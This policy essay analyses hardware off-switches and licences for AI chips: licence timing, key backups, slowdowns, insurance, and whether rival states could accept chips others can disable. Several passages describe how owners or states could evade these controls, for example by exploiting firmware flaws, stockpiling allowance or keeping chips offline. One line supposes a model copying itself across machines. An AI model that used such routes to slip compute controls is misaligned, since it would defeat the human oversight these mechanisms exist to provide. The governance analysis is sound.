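Suppose chips with an off-switch would save a group of hospitals $2 million a year compared with the best alternative, and a long shutdown would cost the group $50 million. On average, the hospitals gain from buying the chips only if the yearly chance of a shutdown is below

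$2 million ÷ $50 million = 4%

An authoriser's record can hardly prove that the yearly chance of a wrongful shutdown is below 4%, because even at 4% the authoriser would have about a 5% chance of going 74 years without one. If the hospitals could limit the loss to $5 million, they could accept a yearly chance of up to 40%, and six years without a wrongful shutdown would be equally strong evidence that the chance is below that level. If they could limit the loss to less than $2 million, they would gain even if a shutdown happened every year, so they would not need to know anything about the authoriser.

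Buyers would still need to know that a limit on the loss from a shutdown will hold, but this is easier to check than what a government will do in a trade dispute, which no test can show. An owner can let the licences of a few chips lapse and measure what still runs, though the result is valid only until somebody changes the firmware. The case for relying on such a limit also fails if the authoriser can cause the limited loss repeatedly, or if the loss is not mainly financial, as for a defence ministry.

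An early critic of off-switches gives some support to the argument for limiting the loss from a shutdown. In 2024 the research organisation RAND proposed two controls for exported chips: a licence requirement, and a "fixed set" rule limiting which chips can exchange data at high speed. Castro (2024), in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, warned that licensing would make users fear that the US government could shut down their computing clusters. Castro considered the fixed set rule, under which an owner can't build a larger cluster but never loses the chips, much narrower and "significantly less controversial". However, Castro wanted policymakers to reject both controls, and was predicting users' reactions rather than reporting a survey.

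### Licence length

A chip with a seven-day licence may run for up to a week after a regulator decides to stop it. If the chip gets a new seven-day licence every day, the buyer always has at least six days to repair a broken link to the authoriser.

The buyer's repair time is at least the licence length minus the time between renewals, while the regulator's longest wait is the full licence length. Renewing a seven-day licence every hour would raise the buyer's minimum to six days and 23 hours without making the regulator wait longer.

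Petrie and Aarne point out that very frequent renewals burden operators. For data centres that keep their chips off outside networks, they suggest a data diode, which lets data in but not out. A diode would not work with Petrie's main security-block design, because the blocks must send out random numbers before they can receive licences.

Whether a week is too long for the regulator depends on the emergency. A smuggler gains little from one more week of computing, but a model copying itself to other machines could do great harm in that time. If the data centre's owner cooperates, staff can cut the power within minutes, even if the licence is still valid. The licence matters when the owner refuses or nobody knows where the chips are. A regulator could therefore give hospitals long licences and the largest training clusters short ones, provided it could detect chips moving from one to the other.

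These figures assume that the chip measures time. Petrie and Aarne note that if it counts work instead, an owner could leave it idle and save the allowance, so a week's worth of computing might last for months. Petrie's security blocks add each licence to the existing allowance instead of replacing it. If the authoriser sent a week's allowance every day, a chip in constant use would build up a surplus of about 180 days within a month. To prevent this, the authoriser would have to send a week's allowance once and then add one day's allowance each day.

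### How a power cut removes the margin

A long licence gives no protection after a power cut if the chip's allowance resets to zero at power-on, as it does in Petrie's security blocks. If a storm cut a data centre's power for ten minutes and its network cable for two days, those chips would be idle for two days. Storms, floods and earthquakes often damage power and network lines together, so the protection could disappear when the owner most needs it.

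Some security features can also cancel the remaining allowance. Petrie suggests that a block reset its counter if it detects tampering with the chip's voltage. Petrie's 2024 firmware design would make a chip discard the rest of its licence if its usage meters gave different readings. A faulty sensor or meter could therefore stop an honest owner's chip.

To keep its allowance through a power cut, a chip needs memory that it can rewrite but an outsider can't. Keeping the allowance would make a justified shutdown slightly less effective. A thief who unplugs a chip with security blocks loses its allowance, but could use up to a week of it if the chip had saved it. For most regulators, letting honest owners restart their chips would be worth this small risk.

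Storing spare licences, which the firmware design allows, can make the regulator wait longer for a shutdown to take effect. One spare seven-day licence doubles the longest wait to 14 days, and each further spare adds another week.

### Lost keys and emergency licences

Losing the authoriser's signing key would permanently stop every chip that accepts only that key. To prevent this, Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, using certified security modules, and controlling physical access to them.

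Extra copies make theft easier, but the authoriser can reduce both risks by splitting the backup into parts. Suppose that, over the life of the chips, each copy or part has a 1% chance of being destroyed and a 0.1% chance of being stolen, all independently:

| Backup method | Chance of losing the key | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1% | 0.1% |
| Three full copies | 0.0001% | 0.3% |
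| Three parts, any two of which rebuild the key | 0.03% | 0.0003% |

If all the backups of a key depend on one password, forgetting it would make them all unusable at once, so an authoriser should practise rebuilding the key. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to protect against theft. This would also limit how many chips could stop working if one key were lost.

Backup copies of the key weaken a justified shutdown only if someone steals them and forges licences. Longer licences help when a key is lost as well as when a connection fails. If licences last seven days and are renewed daily, the authoriser has at least six days to recover the key before any chip that stays powered on has to stop.

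If the key is safe but the network is down, the authoriser can send licences another way. With firmware licensing, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* envisages delivering them on physical media, and Petrie suggests that the owner of disconnected chips could email the chips' identification numbers to the regulator.

Security blocks make emergency delivery of licences harder. A data centre with 10,000 chips and 1,000 blocks per chip would first have to send out 160 megabytes of random numbers. At 64 bytes per signature, a common size, the licences would total 640 megabytes. A satellite internet link could deliver them within minutes, but a satellite phone running at 2,400 bits per second would need about 25 days. A courier could carry the random numbers out and the licences back. But if the power failed in the meantime, the blocks would presumably generate new numbers, making the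 licences useless.

If the authoriser refuses an owner a licence, the owner might pretend to have a network failure and ask for an emergency licence. The emergency office would therefore need the current list of refusals, and could limit its licences to a day or two.

### Computing that needs no licence

A baseline ruleset limits the loss most directly because it lets some of the chip's work continue without a licence. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights and suggest that it could cover small clusters and approved workloads.

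A small cluster would be allowed to run any workload. Its guarantee processors would confirm that the cluster is small and that its outside connections are too slow for it to work as part of a larger one. Petrie and colleagues argue that restricting so little computing power would be largely futile, because a determined criminal could get it elsewhere.

Approved workloads could run on larger clusters too. Authorities would sign particular tasks as safe, such as running a certain model with certain safeguards, or a common scientific simulation. If they approved the most popular models, most of the chips that serve models to users could work without a licence. A hospital could keep using an approved model to read scans after its licence lapsed, but a company training a new model would have to stop.

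This could also make states more willing to join a scheme whose rules they can't veto. Aarne and Petrie note that a state that disliked a new rule could fall back on the baseline, although they doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

Choosing what the baseline should allow is hard. Petrie and Aarne write that a generous baseline leaves regulators little control, while a very strict one is almost the same as having no baseline. The right level may also change. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model) using computers on different continents, linked at ordinary internet speeds. If such methods improve, many small clusters that are harmless on their own could together train a model that regulators want to stop.

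Mistakes in a baseline are hard to correct, because any authority able to force a change to the baseline could also abolish it. An owner who has just lost a licence has strong reasons not to install a fix voluntarily. Approvals of models are equally hard to withdraw, even though a model's dangers may emerge long after release. Petrie and colleagues add that a state able to approve workloads on its own could undermine the international rules.

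Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline to be very difficult to build into early guarantee processors, and security blocks as designed can't provide one because they lock the whole chip. A baseline would also weaken a justified shutdown more than a longer licence would, because the regulator could never stop what the baseline allowed. As a compromise, each approval could last a fixed time, say two years. Owners would be safe from a sudden refusal, and a model that turned out to be dangerous would eventually lose its exemption.

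### Slowing chips instead of stopping them

When a licence expires, the chip could slow down instead of stopping. Ansari reports that RAND's 2024 proposal would have cut the chip to 1% of its performance, while CNAS proposed in the same year to block it completely. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) allows either approach.

At 1% of normal speed, a hundred chips do the work of one, and an answer that took two seconds takes more than three minutes. An owner could save unfinished work and perhaps keep one essential service going, but most businesses would experience this as a shutdown. The regulator would give up little by allowing chips to run this slowly, because 10,000 smuggled chips would do the work of only 100.

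In July 2026, Ma, Forzani and colleagues at Princeton University studied a more adjustable method. They simulated an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, and reduced the size and data rate of its shared cache (a small, fast memory on the chip), increased the cache's delay, and restricted access to the memory inside each processing core. They then measured how much a language model slowed down when reading a prompt and when writing its answer.

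Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size slowed reading by 80% and writing by only 3%, while making the cache's delay eight times longer slowed writing by 80% and reading by only 3%. The deepest cuts to the other two resources slowed reading by about two-thirds and writing by less than a fifth. A regulator who wanted to slow both reading and writing substantially would therefore need to combine at least two of the restrictions.

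In the reading tests, the chip took 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles to settle at its new speed. The paper gives the longest time as about 50 milliseconds, but at the stated clock speed 80,000 cycles take only 0.06 milliseconds. The added circuits would be tiny compared with the rest of the chip.

The restrictions slowed six other programs, including graphics and scientific ones, much less than the language model, except for a physics simulation that relied heavily on the memory inside the cores. A laboratory running simulations would therefore lose less from a wrongful order than from a full shutdown. A hospital using a language model would not benefit in this way, because the circuits can't distinguish its model from a dangerous one.

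These results are simulated and cover running models, not training them, and nobody has yet built the circuits into a chip. Ma and Forzani leave open how to detect a dangerous model and who could order a slowdown. An owner could block an order sent from outside, just as they could block an "off" signal. To work against an uncooperative owner, the slowdown would have to begin automatically when a licence lapsed.

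An 80% slowdown would also weaken a justified shutdown. The owner of 10,000 smuggled chips would still have the computing power of 2,000, and a model attacking a computer network might still succeed, but later. One compromise would be to slow a chip by 80% when its licence lapses, then cut it to 1% of full speed a week later. An honest owner would have that week to correct a mistake while essential work continued.

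### Contracts and escrow

Technical limits reduce the damage from a shutdown, while contracts and insurance determine who pays for the remaining losses. Cloud contracts already offer some compensation for failures. Amazon's standard agreement for rented computers, for example, gives customers credits worth 10%, 30% or 100% of their monthly charge for the service, depending on how long it is unavailable. But lost business can cost a customer far more than the monthly charge, and the agreement excludes failures caused by events outside Amazon's reasonable control, which would probably include a government shutdown order.

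For chips that need licences, a contract could require the seller to refund part of the price for each day that a chip is locked through no fault of the buyer. The refund should depend on a later finding that the buyer had broken no rule, because a seller that also had to pay for justified shutdowns would have a reason to help owners evade them. This is only a proposal, since nobody yet sells AI chips under a governance licence.

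Escrow means leaving something valuable with a neutral agent, who releases it when agreed conditions are met. Software companies already do this with source code, so that customers can maintain a program if its maker goes bankrupt. An escrow agent could hold a signed firmware update that removes a chip's licence requirement, and release it if the authoriser is abolished or permanently loses its key. This would work for chips with updatable firmware, but not for those with keys fixed in silicon. A thief who stole the update could also unlock every chip that accepted it. Splitting the update among several agents would reduce that risk.

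A developer could also leave a model's weights with an escrow agent for its customers. But if the agent released them whenever the model was withdrawn, a justified shutdown order would spread the weights to those customers. The agreement would have to limit release to events such as bankruptcy and require the agent to obey shutdown orders.

### Insurance and compensation

Many cyber insurance policies cover income that a business loses when a supplier's computer systems fail, usually after a waiting period of several hours. But these policies often exclude losses caused by government action. Political risk insurance covers losses from some government acts, such as seizing property or cancelling an export licence. A buyer would need to ask whether either type of policy covers a refused chip licence or a withdrawn model.

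Insurance still requires information about the authoriser, because the insurer has to estimate the chance of a shutdown to set a price, but one insurer can investigate on behalf of a thousand buyers. The harder problem is that one authoriser could stop all those buyers' chips on the same day. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurer Parametrix estimated that large US companies lost $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of it. Insurers facing a similar risk from off-switches might set low limits on what they would pay.

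Insurance could make a justified shutdown a weaker deterrent if it also paid owners who had broken the rules, since they would have less to lose. Policies could exclude shutdowns that a court or independent reviewer had upheld.

Governments could compensate the victims of wrongful orders, but US law gives businesses little assurance of payment. In 1942 the government ordered gold mines to close so that miners and equipment could move to more essential work. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the government owed the mine owners nothing, partly because it had not taken possession of the mines. US court rules generally require anyone who obtains a temporary injunction to provide security in case it proves wrongful, but they exempt the federal government. The AI Kill Switch Act would not create a right to compensation.

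Compensation may make officials hesitate before a justified shutdown, particularly if it comes from their own department's budget. But it can also encourage early reporting of problems. The US Department of Agriculture pays farmers for flocks destroyed to control bird flu partly for this reason. An AI company might likewise report a dangerous fault sooner if a shutdown would not ruin it. A general public fund could pay a fixed daily amount after accidental and wrongful shutdowns, so that officials' departments would not bear the cost and victims would not have to argue at length about lost profits.

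### Switching to another model

Customers of hosted models can already protect themselves by preparing to switch to another model. The June 2026 order named only two of Anthropic's models, so it did not require the company to withdraw its older ones. Software that sends requests to a second model when the first cannot be reached is widely available.

A customer that plans to fall back on an older model has to test it in advance, because it may make more mistakes or respond differently to the same instructions. A bank could send 1% of its routine requests to the backup every day and compare the answers. The backup should come from another developer if the bank is worried about a shutdown order against its current developer as a whole, and from another country if it is worried about one government.

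Falling back to an earlier model usually makes a justified shutdown easier, because officials can withdraw a dangerous model without cutting off everyone who depends on it. The fallback doesn't remove the danger if the earlier model has the same dangerous ability. In June, Anthropic said that other public models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. If so, customers who switched to those models would have kept the ability that worried the government.

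A customer can also keep a copy of a model with public weights on its own computers. The developer cannot withdraw that copy, so it is the most dependable backup for the customer and the hardest for a regulator to shut down.

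## Whether rival states could accept chips that others can disable

A hospital can insure against a shutdown or prepare a backup, but a government that lost its computing power during a conflict could suffer damage that no payment would repair. Ansari argues that better engineering alone can't overcome governments' objections to chips that can be disabled remotely, because a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, would control infrastructure that other countries rely on.

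### The sovereignty objection

The objection is that no state should accept chips that another can disable. It assumes that advanced chips are becoming essential to a modern state, that a foreign government able to disable them has leverage over that state, and that no promise binds a government in a crisis.

Advanced chips are becoming essential. Aarne and Petrie note that if a country's military relied mainly on AI, whoever controlled those systems would effectively control the country. However, states could agree to put switches only in chips used to develop new AI, and not in those used in hospitals and defence systems. This would protect essential services, but not a state's ability to compete in AI. The boundary would also be hard to enforce, because a chip that only runs finished models can still help researchers design the next one.

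Foreign governments already have leverage over chip buyers. Belfield says in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that only one to three companies can carry out many of the steps in making AI chips. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department began requiring export licences for advanced chips shipped to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Belfield proposes extending this leverage through a treaty that would let only states with certified AI regulation import the best chips.

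Export controls block new deliveries of chips, while an off-switch stops chips that are already running. A country that loses access to new chips can use its old ones for years while it looks for another supplier, but if those chips need weekly licences, it has only about a week. An off-switch therefore lets a supplier use its existing leverage much faster, which matters most in a crisis.

Some countries might still accept a switch if the alternative were no chips at all. Aarne and Petrie expect many buyers in countries under US export restrictions would like a way to prove they are obeying the conditions. Those buyers would have good reason to offer location reports before accepting a switch, since the reports might satisfy the exporter without letting it disable the chips.

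Aarne and Petrie describe an arrangement in which each bloc could disable much of the other's AI computing. They don't expect either bloc to do so regularly, but the ability would help a state behind in AI persuade the leader to slow down or share its technology. The threat would be balanced only if both sides depended on AI to a similar degree.

Technical limits can sometimes replace promises. If chips accept new rules only when several governments have signed them, one government can't change the rules on its own. A state with its own chip factories could leave the agreement by making chips without locks, but this would take time and the other states could respond. States may also keep an agreement because breaking it would make them worse off.

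The objection is convincing against a switch that one rival controls alone, but it doesn't show that a state should refuse every kind of agreement, because refusing might lead to an unrestricted AI race.

### What each arrangement asks states to trust

#### Verification only

In a verification-only agreement, states use guarantee processors or other methods to prove they are keeping to agreed limits, for example on the size of training runs, but nobody can disable another state's chips. A state that exceeds the limits, or refuses to show that it hasn't, risks sanctions or the end of the agreement. Aarne and Petrie point out that the owner of the chips always knows what it is proving and can refuse an improper request.

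Each state has to trust that its rival's reports are true and cover nearly all the chips that matter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a form of accounting for this, in which a data centre records what its chips have done, inspectors check the records, and the operator shows that the chips' unaccounted-for time is too short for a forbidden training run.

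Small gaps in records of chip use can add up to a lot of hidden computing. If a data centre with 10,000 chips accounts for 95% of their time, the other 5% equals the work of 500 chips running continuously. A hundred such data centres could hide the work of 50,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many sites, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small ones.

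Another proposal is to restrict chips physically while leaving them running. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast connections to each other but only a slow connection to the outside. The chips could still answer users' questions but couldn't efficiently join a large training run. Most of the methods in the same study need years of research, but inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in.

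Verification can't stop a government from using chips it has reported lost. Aarne and Petrie suggest adding licences to address this, but licences would bring back an off-switch.

#### Time-limited commitments

A state could instead lock its own chips for a limited period. For example, it might program them to block training runs above a certain size until June 1, with no way to unlock them sooner. No foreign government would hold a key. Aarne and Petrie suggest such commitments for owners who want to reassure others about the near future without accepting outside rules indefinitely.

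A state that made a new 90-day commitment every 30 days would always be bound for at least another 60 days. If it stopped renewing, its rivals would have two months' warning. The rivals would have to trust that the lock worked and that the state had no large stock of unlocked chips elsewhere.

The state making the commitment also takes a risk, because its own chips stay locked for almost three months even if its rival starts racing the next day. A shorter commitment reduces this risk but reassures the rival less.

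#### Enforced rules or licences

Enforced rules apply to every chip in the scheme, while licences let an authority stop particular chips. Under either approach, a state has to trust that whoever runs the system won't use it against that state, and that no rival can secretly evade the controls. The benefit is that even missing chips remain under control, so inspectors may have less to do.

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that writing the rules would be hard. A chip would have to detect danger from the computation alone, but a model looking for software flaws runs much the same computation for a defender as for an attacker. They suggest having chips block a few especially dangerous kinds of training and having developers prove that they have tested other powerful models.

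| Arrangement | Who can restrict a state's chips | What the state must trust | Its position if a rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification only | Only the state itself | The rival's reports are true and nearly complete | It can abandon the limits at once |
| Time-limited commitments | Only the state itself, in advance | The rival's locks work and it has few unlocked chips | It must wait for its own commitment to expire |
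| Enforced rules or licences | Whoever signs the rules or licences | The signers won't abuse their power and no rival can escape | Its chips stay restricted until the signers release them or it breaks the lock |

### Why verification alone may be more stable

Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable than enforced rules, even though a state could break it more easily. If one state cheats, its rivals can drop the limits too once they detect it, so the cheater gains only a short head start. Under enforced rules, a state might spend years secretly learning to unlock its chips. When its rivals found out, they would still have to unlock their own, and the cheater could extend its lead in the meantime.

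If a verification-only agreement collapsed, however, states could immediately use every chip for the work they had banned, and the race that followed could be especially dangerous. Aarne and Petrie note that this danger might make the agreement more stable, because a state that cheated would face it too.

Enforcement would be better if a state could cause a catastrophe or gain an unbeatable advantage within hours of breaking the rules, because its rivals would learn of the violation too late to respond. Aarne and Petrie did not find this scenario particularly plausible in April 2025. Governments would need to revisit that judgement regularly, because it depends on how quickly a state can use AI to turn extra computing power into an advantage.

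Enforcement also has an advantage against smugglers and terrorists. Sanctions are unlikely to deter them, and they don't mind causing an agreement to fail.

### When breaking the agreement pays

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to estimate when a state would gain by defecting, which means secretly breaking the agreement. There are two rival states. If one defects and the other finds out, both race to develop AI. The model has three quantities:

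- **U(W)** is the value to a state of winning the race, compared with a value of 1 for keeping the agreement.
- **P(doom)** is the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both states, such as a major war or the loss of human control over AI.
- **P(W|D)** is the probability that the first state to defect wins, provided that there is no catastrophe.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both have a value of 0. Defection doesn't pay if

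U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

For their main example, Aarne and Petrie assume that winning is worth 1.5 and that the chance of catastrophe is 10%. The condition becomes

1.5 × 0.9 × P(W|D) < 1

so the first defector's chance of winning must stay below 1 ÷ 1.35, or about 74%. Two equal rivals would each have a 50% chance if neither had a head start. Verification therefore doesn't have to detect cheating instantly, only before the cheat's chance of winning rises from 50% to 74%.

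The paper also gives a level of risk above which defection is never worthwhile, even for a state that is certain to win. The printed formula is 1 ÷ U(W), but the condition above gives 1 − 1 ÷ U(W). If winning is worth 1.5, the risk of catastrophe must exceed 33%, while the printed formula gives 67%. If winning is worth 4, the risk must exceed 75%, while the printed formula gives 25%. The printed formula makes agreements look too safe when states value winning highly.

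#### How much the assumptions matter

The result changes sharply with the value of winning. The table shows the level below which the first defector's chance of winning must stay:

| Value of winning | If the chance of catastrophe is 10% | If it is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 93% | Defection never pays |
| 1.5 | 74% | 95% |
| 2 | 56% | 71% |
| 3 | 37% | 48% |
| 5 | 22% | 29% |

If a state needs less than a 50% chance of winning to make defection worthwhile, it would gain by defecting against an equal rival even if the rival noticed immediately. With a 10% chance of catastrophe, this happens once winning is worth more than about 2.2 times the agreement.

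Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise. They estimate that the value would be between 2 and 10 for a state that valued additional territory and resources in proportion to their amount. A government that expected victory to bring lasting dominance might well be in that range, and its rival could not reliably tell whether it was.

Their 10% estimate for the chance of catastrophe is also uncertain. They base it partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They reason that the risk would be higher in an uncontrolled race. But stability depends on what each government believes, and a leader who dismisses the danger will be more willing to race.

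In the model, losing to a rival is also no better than a catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie concede is unrealistic. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit in their main example falls from 74% to about 68%, because a failed attempt to win is less bad.

The two states may also start unequal. If the leader has an 80% chance of winning, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to it, slightly more than the 1 it would get from an equal agreement. The other state would have to offer concessions, such as trade or access to technology, that made the agreement worth at least 8% more to the leader.

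Suspicion can break an agreement that both states prefer. Suppose the first to defect has a 60% chance of winning, with the other values unchanged. Defecting first is worth 0.81 and defecting second is worth 0.54. If a state thinks there is a probability q that its rival is about to defect, the value of waiting is

(1 − q) × 1 + q × 0.54 = 1 − 0.46q

This falls below 0.81 when q exceeds about 41%. A state that suspicious would do better to defect first, even though it would rather keep the agreement. Frequent, credible proof of compliance helps by keeping suspicion low.

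Nobody can measure most of these quantities, so the model can't predict whether a real agreement would last. It does show that detecting cheating quickly may not be enough to preserve an agreement if one government badly wants to win.

### A state that frees its own chips and disables everyone else's

In the worst case for enforced rules, a state secretly unlocks its own chips and then refuses to sign new rules, so only its rivals' chips stop when the current version expires. That state's chance of winning could then approach 100%. If winning is worth 1.5, this plan would be unattractive only if the risk of catastrophe were above one-third. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that this possibility alone could make enforced rules unacceptable to many important states.

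A state would be slow to disable the off-switch if it had to open and alter each chip by hand, but a firmware flaw could let it do so on a very large number of chips at once.

Letting a majority extend the old rules helps only if there are at least three approvers. If the United States and China are the only approvers, a majority means both, so either can still stop the other's chips. Requiring only one signature would bring back the danger of secret extensions.

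Another proposal is for each bloc to build the tamper-proof enclosures for the other's chips, so that neither designs an enclosure it might want to defeat. Aarne and Petrie consider this promising for the enclosure but not for the guarantee processor, because a bloc could build flaws into the processor and use them to restrict its rival's chips.

States could also design the chips to unlock if no new rules arrived for, say, six months. Refusing to sign new rules would then eventually unlock a rival's chips instead of disabling them. But smugglers could unlock stolen chips by keeping them offline for six months. It might be safer for each state to keep a reserve of chips without locks, under seals that foreign inspectors check. A state whose other chips had stopped could openly break the seals. The reserve would have to be large enough to keep essential services running but too small to win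 an AI race.

### How much proof would be enough

No state can be certain that its rival's chips are tamper-proof. Ansari argues that the standard should depend on the attacker. For companies and well-funded criminals, breaking the lock only has to cost more than obeying the rules. Governments have laboratories that can alter a chip's circuits, so for them the aim should be to make tampering detectable. Ansari's model for this is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks nuclear activities through records, site visits, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images.

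This is a sensible standard for physical tampering, because a state would have to alter thousands of chips to gain much. Aarne and Petrie propose thoroughly testing a random one in every 1,000 finished devices. If a state had altered 1,000 of them, the chance of at least one being in the sample would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With 5,000 altered devices, the chance exceeds 99%. After installation, the devices could record when they were switched off, and owners would have to explain any gaps to inspectors, since someone might have tampered with the devices during that time.

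The nuclear comparison has limits, several of which Ansari acknowledges. Border guards can detect radioactive material, but chips give off no such signal. A thief can copy a model's weights but not uranium. The nuclear system also took decades to build. Most importantly for off-switches, the IAEA works with the consent of member states and can't shut down their reactors remotely, so it is a precedent for verification but not for letting foreigners control an off-switch.

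Inspectors also have to detect tampering in time to prevent damage. A firmware attack may leave no physical marks, and discovering it six months later may be too late.

Chips should be easier to control than nuclear goods in one respect, because fewer companies make them. Belfield notes that many steps of AI chip production have only one to three companies, while each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters restrict has between six and 59 manufacturers. But Ansari warns that chipmaking might become too dispersed to control between about 2032 and 2036, around the time that the mechanisms a treaty needs would be ready.

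### Governments' positions and talks

In the H20 dispute, China treated a possible foreign off-switch as a security threat. In July 2026 it also denounced a move to add three export control measures, including the Chip Security Act, to the US defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

When the United States tightened its chip controls in November, China's foreign ministry called the new rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures to protect "national sovereignty, security and development interests" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Both statements concerned export controls, not off-switches, but a government that considers a refused sale an attack on its sovereignty is unlikely to welcome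 chips that a foreign power can disable after the sale.

Other countries have similar concerns. Pakistan's foreign minister told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology", according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Pakistan is a founding member of an AI cooperation organisation that China launched in July with 29 countries.

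The US government also opposes international control of AI. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control it. Two days later, before meeting President Xi Jinping in Washington, Trump wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and said that China agreed. Xi, however, called that day for AI to remain "always under human control".

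Even so, Roytburg reports that the two governments held their first AI dialogue in September and that the United States proposed that each notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that, after the summit, they agreed to set up a channel for such incidents and scheduled another dialogue for November.

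Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). BigGo Finance reported that they also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI (*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). But Trump still opposed global regulation (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Ng reported that the two sides had not settled their disputes over AI chips and export controls (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

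An incident channel is a much smaller step than any of the arrangements Aarne and Petrie compare. It lets one government warn another, but it doesn't prove the warning is true or give either side power over the other's chips. At the Security Council, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed going further. Governments would first agree on narrow bans, such as one on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build systems to verify each other's compliance. That order would let rivals test whether they could trust each other's evidence before anyone had to accept an off-switch.

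Congress is considering a ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation newer than the H200, to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). If it passes, few of China's newest chips will be American, so a switch in US products would give Washington little control over them. Countries that still buy from the United States, such as Malaysia and Brazil, would probably have to decide sooner whether to accept chips with a switch. An agreement with China would also have to commit China to putting the switch in Chinese-made chips.
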